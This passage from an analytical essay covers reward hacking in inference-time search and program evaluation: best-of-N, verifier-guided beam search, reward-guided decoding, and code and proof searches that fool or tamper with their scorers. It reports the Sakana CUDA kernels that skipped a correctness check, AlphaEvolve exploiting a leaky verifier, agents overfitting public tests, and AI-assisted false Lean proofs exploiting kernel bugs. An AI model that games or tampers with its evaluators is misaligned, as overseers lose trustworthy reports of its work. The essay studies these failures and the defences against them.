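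The N × p limit would still apply to a generator that did try to exploit the scorer, but p might no longer be small. If earlier training had led it to write exploits in 5 per cent of its answers, best-of-16 would select one 56 per cent of the time.

The limit also applies only to the answer that the system delivers. Discarded texts have no further effect, but if the candidates are programs that the system runs to score them, a program can cause damage without being selected. Suppose that one program in 10,000 would overwrite part of the scorer. With 10,000 candidates, Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 16 would reduce the chance of delivering such a program from as much as 63 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The system would still have a 63 per cent chance of running at least one, and a permanent change to the scorer would affect every later round.

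## Search within an answer: step verifiers and reward-guided decoding

Best-of-N sampling generates every candidate in full before scoring any of them, so it uses as much compute on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on one that might succeed. If a scorer can evaluate unfinished answers, the system can drop the bad ones early. But the scorer then influences the answer many times instead of once, and selection can move the result much further from what the generator would have produced.

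### Beam search with a step-level verifier

Beam search is a common form of verifier-guided search in mathematics. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a simple version with two settings, K and b. The generator writes K versions of the first step, and the selector keeps the b that the verifier scores highest. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each one kept, which brings the total back to K, and the cycle repeats until the b solutions kept are complete.

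With K = 64 and b = 8, the system extends each of eight unfinished solutions in eight ways, then keeps the best eight of the 64 results.

The verifier can be an outcome-supervised value model or a process reward model. A value model estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in a correct answer. To train one, Yu, Li and Wang had the generator solve each training problem 50 or 100 times and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps and predicts whether each step is correct. If a solution starts adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, a process reward model should approve every step because none contains an error, but a value model should give the plan a low score because the generator will probably make a mistake before the end.

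Step-level scores also matter for AI agents that use external tools. According to *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests process reward models for such agents, a score for the final result alone often gives too little guidance in long tasks.

Selecting at every step can raise an answer's probability far more than selecting once among complete answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the generator writes K versions of the next block of text and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The amplification limit of K applies to each block separately, so the limits multiply over a whole answer. With K = 4 and ten blocks, an answer can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the generator. Ordinary best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but can make an answer at most four times as likely.

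An exploit gets near the million-fold limit only if the scorer gives the top score to text leading to it in every block, including early ones where the exploit may not have appeared yet. The upper bound on the divergence also grows with the number of blocks. Here it is 10 × (log 4 − 3/4), or about 6.4 nats, roughly the same as for best-of-1,600. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, selecting block by block reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-K with as few as a tenth of the candidates.

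### When search does worse than sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They tested two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

With one finished solution, search guided by a process reward model had over 20 percentage points more coverage on GSM8K than repeated sampling. The advantage had disappeared by 16 solutions, and search was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, search guided by a value model fell behind at only 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32, even though it used more computation. The generator wrote eight versions of each step for every solution it finished.

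Search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems, the kind developers mainly use it for. The table gives the difference in coverage between the two methods, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. For the last row, the researchers left the hardest problems out of training.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
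|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Most of the failures came from the verifier. In 77 to 89 per cent of the problems that value-guided search failed to solve, the generator had produced a workable partial solution at every step, but at some step the search discarded every workable one. Such a mistake is serious because the search continues only from the partial solutions it kept. Repeated sampling avoids this because it never discards a solution halfway.

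Stronger verifiers might have given better results, because the ones tested were as small as the generators and the labels used to train the process reward models were noisy. Higher coverage also helps a user only if the system picks a correct solution from the 32. Repeated sampling's advantage is therefore most useful where a tool such as a proof checker can reliably identify correct solutions.

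More candidates can make selection more accurate when the scorer reads complete answers. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions for which Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced at least one correct answer, the system chose a correct answer more often as the number of samples grew, even though it had more wrong ones to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer that is also well written and easy to check.

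A verifier has less information to judge when a solution is only half written. In Yu, Li and Wang's experiments, selection improved when the system first finished each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the completed version. Choosing partly at random which partial solutions to keep helped more, raising selection accuracy by about 11 percentage points on unfamiliar problems.

Beam search can also raise the score while worsening something the scorer doesn't measure. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied it to a model that builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. When the scorer rated only visual appeal, the average score rose from 6.06 to 7.75, but a separate measure of how well the images matched their prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The researchers call this "verifier hacking".

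The appeal scorer doesn't use the prompt, so its ratings of beauty may have been accurate while the search discarded images that showed what the user had asked for. Picking the most appealing of 390 complete images lowered the match to the prompt by the same amount, which suggests the scorer mattered more than the search method. With a scorer trained on human preferences, beam search raised that scorer's rating from 0.94 to 1.68 without lowering either of the other measures.

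### Steering every token

Reward-guided decoding applies a score before each token. Its aim is easiest to state for complete answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes the answer y, and let r(y) be the answer's score. The target is a new distribution, π*:

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The positive number β sets how much the scores count. A large β leaves the generator's probabilities almost unchanged, while a very small β gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answers the generator can write. Soft best-of-N uses the same weighting, with λ in place of 1/β, and gets closer to this target as N grows.

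Software can't list every possible answer, so it needs a rule for choosing one token at a time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the rule using a *value function*, V. The value of an unfinished answer is its expected exponentiated score:

V(unfinished answer) = average of exp(r(y)/β) over the generator's possible completions

The software then multiplies each token's probability by the value of the answer with that token added:

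new probability of the token ∝ generator's probability × V(answer so far + token)

Suppose β = 1 and a generator writes two-word weather reports. It begins with "Sunny" or "Rainy" equally often. After "Sunny" it always writes "today", and after "Rainy" it writes "today" or "tomorrow" equally often.

| Report | Generator's probability | Exponentiated score | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
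| Sunny today | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Rainy today | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Rainy tomorrow | 1/4 | 5 | 5/4 | 5/8 |

"Sunny" has a value of 1, and "Rainy" has a value of 3, the average of 1 and 5. Since the generator is equally likely to begin with either word, the software chooses them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. After "Rainy", it chooses "today" with probability 1/6 and "tomorrow" with probability 5/6. The chance of "Rainy tomorrow" is therefore 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, exactly the target.

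The rule works for answers of any length. Each token's new probability equals its old probability times the value after the token, divided by the value before it. Multiplying these probabilities across the answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the generator's probability for the whole answer times exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant.

Researchers often write the multiplier as exp(Q/β), where Q is the token's estimated future score. The rule reaches the target only if Q equals β log V, which generally differs from the average score. In the weather example, the scores after "Rainy" are 0 and about 1.61, so their average is 0.80. Exponentiating that average gives a multiplier of 2.24 instead of 3, so the software would choose "Rainy" 69 per cent of the time instead of 75.

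In *Q♯* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier methods, such as Mudgal and colleagues' method and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024), for using the plain average. Mudgal and colleagues had noted that their token-by-token objective was more restrictive than the whole-answer objective used in reward training.

### The same target as reward training

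Reward training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It then looks for a distribution q that maximises:

average score under q − β × (divergence of q from π)

The distribution π* is the unique best solution. To see why, rewrite the same quantity as:

β log V(empty answer) − β × (divergence of q from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π*. In the weather example, the unchanged generator achieves 0.40 on this objective, and always writing "Rainy tomorrow" achieves only 0.22 because of the penalty. The target distribution achieves 0.69, the maximum.

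Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, accordingly treat training and guided decoding as two ways of approximating one formula. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses the formula to steer recommendations, with business feedback as the score. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also uses it, deriving its guidance for language models from the same penalised objective.

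A generator with frozen weights, guided by an exact value function, therefore produces answers from the same distribution that penalised training aims for. Guidance can also change behaviour that training fails to change. Zhou and colleagues tested models that had to find a path through a star-shaped network but had learned to pick the first branch at random. Two standard training methods, REINFORCE and RPO, didn't correct this shortcut, but guiding the frozen generator with a learned value model corrected it almost completely. In other experiments, a value model with one billion parameters steered a generator with 70 billion.

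### What follows for a generator with frozen weights

The equivalence means that frozen weights can't by themselves make behaviour safe. Turner's argument concerns how reward changes a model, and guided decoding doesn't change the generator. But if ideal penalised training would produce a model that gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time, exact decoding with the same score and the same β would give them at the same rate.

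Exact guidance also removes a practical protection of best-of-N, which is unlikely to sample very rare answers. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a generator that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a scorer that accepts only strings without a c. About one in 640 million 50-letter strings is acceptable, so best-of-N would need hundreds of millions of samples to have a good chance of finding one. With an exact value function, the software never chooses c, so its first string is acceptable. An equally rare exploit could become common if it earned a high enough score and the value function predicted that score.

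This gives guided decoding a kind of forecast that best-of-N lacks, but it covers only the score of the current answer. The system still has no incentive to alter a scorer that the answer can't affect, such as an isolated reward model that reads finished text. But if an answer could alter the scorer before being scored, an exact value function would include the inflated score in its forecast. Guided decoding would then favour opening words that lead towards tampering, whereas best-of-N could select tampering only after sampling a complete example by chance.

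Keeping the generator's weights frozen may still matter, because a generator trained on scores might encode what its scorer prefers and carry those preferences into tasks where nothing scores it. In guided decoding, a separate value model can hold this information instead, and switching that model off restores the generator's original behaviour.

However, the value model can itself behave like a trained system. If a developer replaced the reward model, software that relied on a learned value model would keep selecting for the old reward model's preferences until someone retrained the value model.

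### Approximate values

One reply is that no real language system has an exact value function. Computing one would usually mean averaging over far too many possible completions, so developers train a network on a sample of them to predict the value. The equivalence with training then holds only approximately, and guided decoding may be much weaker than it would be with an exact value function.

Some results support this reply. Wang and colleagues tried Mudgal and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, average reward fell quickly as they strengthened the guidance. With another, it rose by at most 0.06, and doubling the data for the value model didn't help. *Value Augmented Sampling* also reports higher reward and less over-optimisation than PPO, a standard training algorithm, so approximate guidance can be safer in practice than training.

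But an inaccurate value function can also skew answers in ways the score doesn't favour. Suppose that, in Rohatgi and colleagues' example of strings of letters, the estimated value is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is "a". The software then chooses "a" about 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it adds about 240 extra "a"s, nearly five times the typical random variation.

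Approximate guidance can even make outputs more extreme than exact guidance would. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study image generators that gradually refine random noise. To save computation, guidance software usually estimates the value from a few simulated final images. The researchers prove that this can overshoot the target and make the results too similar, even with a very simple score. In one case covered by their formulas, exact guidance would reduce output variance to 33 per cent of the original, but estimating the value from one simulated image reduces it to 14 per cent.

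Using more simulated images corrects this only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead weaken the guidance in the early stages, which requires no extra computation. They call the overshoot reward hacking, but they measure it against the target distribution. If the score is a poor guide to quality, exact guidance can still produce bad images.

Developers may be tempted to strengthen the guidance in language models because the target keeps much of the generator's bias. Wang and colleagues describe a generator that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. If a user rates the left-leaning reply 1 and the neutral reply 2, guidance with β = 1 raises the neutral share only to 23 per cent. Exaggerating the scores to 0 and 3 raises it to 69 per cent.

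Guiding decoding too strongly also causes over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues guided Qwen3-8B with a method in which the reward model scores each partial answer as if it were complete. As they strengthened the guidance, the average reward rose, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as unguided ones fell below 40 per cent. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline but lowered the average reward.

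The paper's own method exaggerates the difference between better and worse answers but keeps the scores within a fixed range. GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as those from ordinary guidance about 67 per cent of the time.

Computing time gives developers another reason to approximate. *FastGuide* (2026) concerns diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over a series of steps. Computing the guidance takes most of the time in these systems, so *FastGuide* computes it once and reuses it for several tokens.

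More computation can also correct some of the errors. Rohatgi and colleagues let the software delete its latest token and try again, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates. They prove that this procedure can get arbitrarily close to the target distribution if the final score is exact and every intermediate estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth. The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, whereas sampling complete answers can take exponentially long. The inaccuracy of today's value models is therefore only weak evidence that guided decoding will stay far from its target. The practical gains so far are modest. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python programs, backtracking matched the intended range of lengths better than ordinary guidance but did no better on the mix of data types.

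## When candidates are executed before they are scored

When a system runs candidate programs before scoring them, a program may be able to influence the scorer and raise its own score. Developers and outside testers have caught candidates earning false scores in several such systems. In most cases the candidate exploited a weakness without altering the scorer, but in at least one it probably interfered with the scoring itself.

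### AlphaEvolve's search within a search

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, puts high-scoring programs into later prompts so that its language models can write improved versions of them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. When they wanted a good mathematical object and didn't need to understand how the system had found it, they used a "search mode" that puts a second search inside the first:

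1. A language model writes a program whose job is to look for a good object, such as a tight packing of shapes.
2. The program gets a fixed amount of time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.
3. The evaluator scores the program by the best object it finds.
4. Some of the better programs go into later prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers chose this design because calling a language model is slow and expensive, while the program it writes can try millions of objects quickly and at little cost. But it also weakens the protection that the amplification limit gives in best-of-N, because in search mode the limit applies to the programs and not to the objects they find. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives the top score to one object in a million. A program that tries ten million objects at random is almost certain to find one, even if no language model would ever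 have written that object.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup of a problem instead of solving it. One cause was a "leaky verifier" that checked only a limited number of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all 101 points, but it is negative everywhere else and reaches −1 halfway between neighbouring points. If dipping below zero helps the score, a search will tend to move towards functions like this one. They report that the system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

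In all these cases, the candidates fool the scorer, meaning that the evaluator runs exactly as written but gives too high a score. A language model may have written an exploit deliberately, but the search would have kept an accidental one just as readily, so the exploit doesn't show that the generator had any aim.

Unlike best-of-N, the loop can assemble an exploit in stages. Suppose a cheat needs two unrelated changes to a program, and each change turns up in one new program out of 100. Best-of-N needs a single new program that contains both, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the first change alone raises the score a little, AlphaEvolve can keep that program, with no plan for the second change, and generate new versions of it. In the most favourable case, where every later program builds on the first find, the whole cheat takes about 200 attempts.

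### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a search that bypassed its evaluator comes from the startup Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that the company promised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

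Outsiders who tried the kernels couldn't confirm this. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

On 22 February Sakana published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page reproduces. The company thanked readers, including one with the handle main_horse, for testing the kernels and discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". A memory exploit in the evaluation code let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since made the evaluation more robust, which would eliminate "many" of the loopholes.

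Jack Clark summed up the episode in *Import AI 401* by writing that the system "essentially marked its own homework" (Clark, 2025). The missing check is enough to explain very large gains. Suppose an operation takes 10 milliseconds in PyTorch and a correct new kernel takes 8. A kernel that skips nearly all the work might take 0.1 milliseconds. It would score nothing under a working correctness check, but without one it easily wins the round because it is 100 times as fast as the original.

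Tampering seems a better label for this than fooling, though Sakana's description is consistent with both. The kernel might have overwritten something the evaluator needed, so that the check never ran properly, which would be tampering. Or the evaluator might have left the correct answer in memory, and a kernel that wrote nothing might have received the same stretch of memory for its output, so that the evaluator compared the correct answer with itself. In either case, the kernel got its score through the evaluator's memory while the kernel was running. The second case is harder to classify, because the kernel would have supplied a false input by doing nothing.

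Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, had a more mundane explanation, which was that the company's original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way". The two accounts are compatible, because if a programmer leaves a bug in the evaluation, a search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will keep kernels that benefit from the bug. The case therefore shows that search can exploit the scoring code without weight updates, though not that any language model intended to.

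### False gains over many steps

Reward hacking in a single famous system could be a fluke. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measures how common false gains are when agents repeatedly rewrite code to improve a score. The researchers used three frontier models in five agent configurations and analysed thousands of runs. The agents could see their results on a public set of evaluations, and the researchers also tested the code on a hidden set. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved results on the public set but not the hidden one.

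By that measure, 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on KernelBench, a set of tasks in speeding up GPU kernels, were reward hacking, as were 46.8 per cent of those on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design.

These percentages cover much more than cheating. A kernel that an agent has tuned to the input sizes in the public tests may be no faster on other sizes, and an honest programmer could easily make the same mistake. Such code counts as fooling in the sense used here because the public scorer rates it too highly, and so would a kernel that broke its evaluator. A developer can therefore use the percentages to judge how far to trust a public score, but not to estimate how often agents interfere with scorers.

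The gap also widened as the agents took more steps. At 10 steps, 26.4 per cent of the optimisations were reward hacking, and at 100 steps 57.8 per cent were. Extra steps give extra chances for a false gain, so this share could rise even if the agents got no better at exploiting their tests. If every block of ten steps carried the same independent 26.4 per cent chance of a lasting false gain, about 95 per cent of runs (1 − 0.736¹⁰) would have one by step 100, far more than the measured figure. The comparison is crude, since a later step can also bring a real gain that removes a run from the count. Still, repeated selection of lucky errors could produce a rise of this size or larger.

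The researchers also tried to reduce reward hacking through retrospection, in which the agent pauses to criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a suspicious jump in the score. On KernelBench this reduced reward hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce reward hacking, and in some settings it was followed by an increase. One might expect an agent's honest review to expose false gains fairly reliably if most were deliberate, but if they are mostly overfitting, the agent may know no better than its developer which improvements will carry over. The mixed results fit the overfitting explanation a little better, though an agent that cheats knowingly might also write a dishonest review.

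Evaluators have many weaknesses for a search to find. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a computer's command line. In 323 of the tasks (16 per cent), frontier models given only the task description could pass by exploiting the verifier, which was typically handwritten. The audit measures how many verifiers are vulnerable, but not how often an ordinary search would hit a vulnerability.

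### Precautions for program evaluators

Part of the advice to AlphaEvolve customers in Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* concerns the score formula rather than the evaluator's security. If the score adds up several sub-scores, the search may raise one without improving the rest. Google advises developers to lower that sub-score's weight and expect to need two or three trial runs. A similar problem arises when the penalty for breaking a constraint is too small. Suppose program A obeys a constraint and scores 10, while program B breaks it by 3 units and scores 14 before the penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, B wins by 11 to 10. With a penalty of 2 points per unit, B drops to 8 and A wins. Because the formula rewards breaking the constraint when the penalty is small, Google advises raising the penalty substantially or stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid.

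The other precautions are aimed at the evaluator itself. Each has a gap that follows from how it works.

| Precaution | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the program's structure for forbidden commands, such as those that open files or run further code | Direct attempts to reach the scorer | An exploit made of ordinary arithmetic, like a function that is negative only between test points |
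| Confirm that the code outside the section open to change is still the same | Edits to the surrounding program | Changes made in memory during the run |
| Run the program twice on the same input | High scores that came from random luck | An exploit that works every time |
| Distrust a run that ends in microseconds | A program that just returns a stored answer | A stored answer inside a slow program |
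| Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see | Code that the model tailors to the scorer's details | A loophole that the search hits blindly |
| Test the winners on new data after the search | Overfitting and leaked test data | A weakness that the new test shares |

Hiding the scoring code from the language model does not isolate it, because the program that the model writes may still be able to open the file when it runs. The ban on file commands helps close that gap, so the two precautions work better together than either does alone. Neither replaces a scorer that runs from a clean copy on results collected out of the program's reach.

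Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make an evaluator's random choices the same every time and its scores repeatable. But a program that happens to do well on those choices will keep its advantage for the whole search, which makes the final test on new data more important. Zhong and colleagues propose looking for a verifier's weaknesses beforehand with a "hacker–fixer loop", which alternates between attacking the verifier and repairing it, so that nobody has to patch every task by hand.

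### Proof checkers and the programs inside proofs

A stricter scorer can also check the winners after a search. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a construction, Gemini Deep Think to prove that it worked, and AlphaProof to rewrite the proof in Lean. This was possible only because the proof was fairly elementary. For harder cases, they had to check the argument themselves.

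Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Every proof must pass Lean's *kernel*, a small core program unrelated to CUDA kernels, which should accept a proof only if each step obeys the rules of logic, however persuasive it looks. If selection can exploit even this kind of scorer, we have little reason to expect a hand-written test suite to be safe.

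A proof file in Lean can contain metaprograms, which are pieces of code that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to automate routine steps and add notation. In the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas, who work with such tools, explain that this code can also redefine the command that introduces a theorem, write to the disk or damage the Lean installation. Opening an untrusted proof in the ordinary way therefore means executing the candidate before scoring it.

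A tool called Comparator separates running a candidate from checking it. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the proof as inert data. It then compares that data with a trusted file containing the theorem's statement, without running any more of the author's code. After the export, the candidate is text again and can affect the checker only through what the checker reads.

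Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a guide for people who hear that a theorem must be right because Lean accepted it. According to the guide, they should first ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem that someone meant to prove. Its example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and no proof of it will pass. However, a search that was free to prove or disprove the statement could return a correct one-line disproof. The kernel would be right to accept it, but Fermat's theorem would be unaffected.

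A search can select for such mistakes if the generator writes the statement as well as the proof. Out of 1,000 attempts to formalise and prove a difficult theorem, the ones that accidentally state something easier are the most likely to pass. Anyone who treated a pass as proof of the original theorem would be misled, even if the checker worked correctly. Comparator prevents this only if a person has checked the statement in the trusted file.

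That can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement relies on around 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable for mistakes that would make the theorem false, as the zeros did for Fermat's Last Theorem, because then no proof should exist. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove, because a search for proofs would favour those.

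### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, a false proof about the Collatz conjecture passed both the Lean kernel and a second, independent checker. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 under a procedure that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing had found no exception.

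On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the result to a missing check in the kernel. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel dropped some information before checking it. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source files would have rejected the bad definition, but a metaprogram can pass a definition directly to the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

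The second checker, nanoda, did check the expression that the kernel never inspected, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Its developer had fixed the bug about a week earlier, but Kumar's file was checked with an older copy. According to de Moura, the proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept that expression.

This exploit fooled the checkers without tampering with them. The metaprogram only delivered the bad definition, and both checkers ran as written but gave the wrong verdict. Lean (2026) confirms in its notes on the repaired version that the exploit worked even through Comparator, so it didn't depend on running code next to the kernel. Isolating a scorer protects it from tampering, but it can still make mistakes.

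The evidence suggests that the exploit was a deliberate demonstration rather than an accidental result of searching for a disproof. Lean credits Kumar with discovering the fault, and Max writes that Kumar used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which relies on a rival checker he had co-written. Max's account is second-hand, but the structure of the proof supports it, since an accidental exploit would have had to hit two unrelated faults at once. Kumar believes the two faults came to light together by coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the timing was due to models becoming strong enough to find both.

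A person, or a person and a model together, fitted the proof in the Collatz file to the weaknesses of two scorers, so the file is more than a lucky error that selection kept. But the wish to get a false proof accepted apparently came from the person. The file is therefore evidence of what AI can help someone do to a checker on request, and only weak evidence of what a proof search does when someone asks for a genuine proof.

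### Which faults a search met by accident

The nearest thing to an accidental exploit came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. In May 2025, a participant in a Lean community (2025) discussion traced three of its wrong solutions to a fault in Lean that the model had "apparently exploited". The participant said DeepSeek would have caught the problem by checking that the theorem existed after the proof had run. DeepSeek's developers were using an old version of Lean, and the same example failed on the newest one.

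This was also a case of fooling the checker, this time while the model was looking for proofs. Three solutions had the same fault, which suggests that the model wrote such proofs fairly often. Earlier training may have rewarded the model for writing them, or the model may have produced the fault by chance in a few samples that the checker then accepted, but three examples are too few to tell which.

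Other Lean faults from 2026 came from people who used AI to find bugs, or at least there is no sign that a proof search ran into them:

- Patrick Hulin found a kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting it requires a metaprogram in the same running process as the kernel, so users of Comparator were safe. The kernel itself would be unaltered, which makes this fooling, but a program with that much access could also tamper with the kernel's memory.
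- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several programming mistakes in the kernel. Later notes from Lean (2026) describe another fault that he reported using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from it. These false proofs would fool the kernel.
- A security company was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it found that two parts of Lean could give different answers to the same calculation. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. This was also fooling. It bypassed the kernel's own checking by relying on Lean's compiler, and a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed as much.

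One fault in Lean's August 2026 notes shows how a proof could alter the checker that scores it, not just get a wrong result from it. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an overflowing counter could corrupt the running kernel's memory, and an attacker could build on this to prove a contradiction. The notes describe the repair as a vulnerability fix and do not indicate that any proof search had exploited the fault.

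Max argues that some of the faults OpenAI reported may have been discovered when models cheated during training, and that outsiders can't tell whether they were. By December, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had still not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. DeepSeek's three solutions don't necessarily contradict him, because a model can exploit a fault without trying to. His statement also covers only what has become public, and most large-scale training on Lean happens inside companies.

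### Second checkers and verified checkers

Lean's developers recommend passing important proofs through several independently written checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this helps much. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and one such checker, nanoda, had now failed as well. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

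The record since then is mixed, but better than he feared. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes that the cybersecurity AI had found by the start of August. Later that month, nanoda rejected both exploits that OpenAI's agent had built, but it accepted a false proof that relied on another kernel fault. A second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. For example, lean4lean shared the fault behind the Collatz file because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

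Even independent checkers only make exploits rarer, so they are a strong defence against a few honest mistakes but a weaker one against a very large search. Suppose two checkers each wrongly pass one proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Only one proof in a million will wrongly pass both, but a search that makes a million attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

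Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the Collatz fault was in those rules. Other systems start from a few basic rules and derive everything else from them, which is laborious but leaves less code that has to be right. If soundness is the main concern, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof of its correctness.

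Lean now has a verified checker too, called con-leche. Breitner had just finished it when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and people turned to con-leche to check the proof. Verifying a checker addresses errors in its logic, but it doesn't show that the statement being proved is the intended one or protect the machine the checker runs on. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips, as a reminder that a program can interfere with its surroundings in ways its developers never modelled.

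He and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof of a significant result will get past both Comparator and people within a year. To count, the proof must take at least 48 hours to expose even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have spent time on it. Thomas is betting that this won't happen. He expects models to cheat and checkers to have more faults, but he thinks exploits are too fragile to go undetected when people inspect a proof in several ways. For instance, the bad definition in the Collatz file causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code and tries to load it.

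## When scores are shown to the generator

Some systems return scores to the generator, which ordinary best-of-N sampling does not do. AlphaEvolve and DeepSeek's proof search build later prompts from earlier outputs and their evaluations, and many coding agents read the test results for one attempt before writing the next. The weights can stay fixed, but the argument from identical samples no longer applies, because including "your last answer scored 0.3" in the prompt can substantially change which answers are likely to come next.

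The amplification limit weakens for the same reason. In a later round it becomes:

chance that the system delivers the answer ≤ N × (probability of the answer given the earlier answers and scores)

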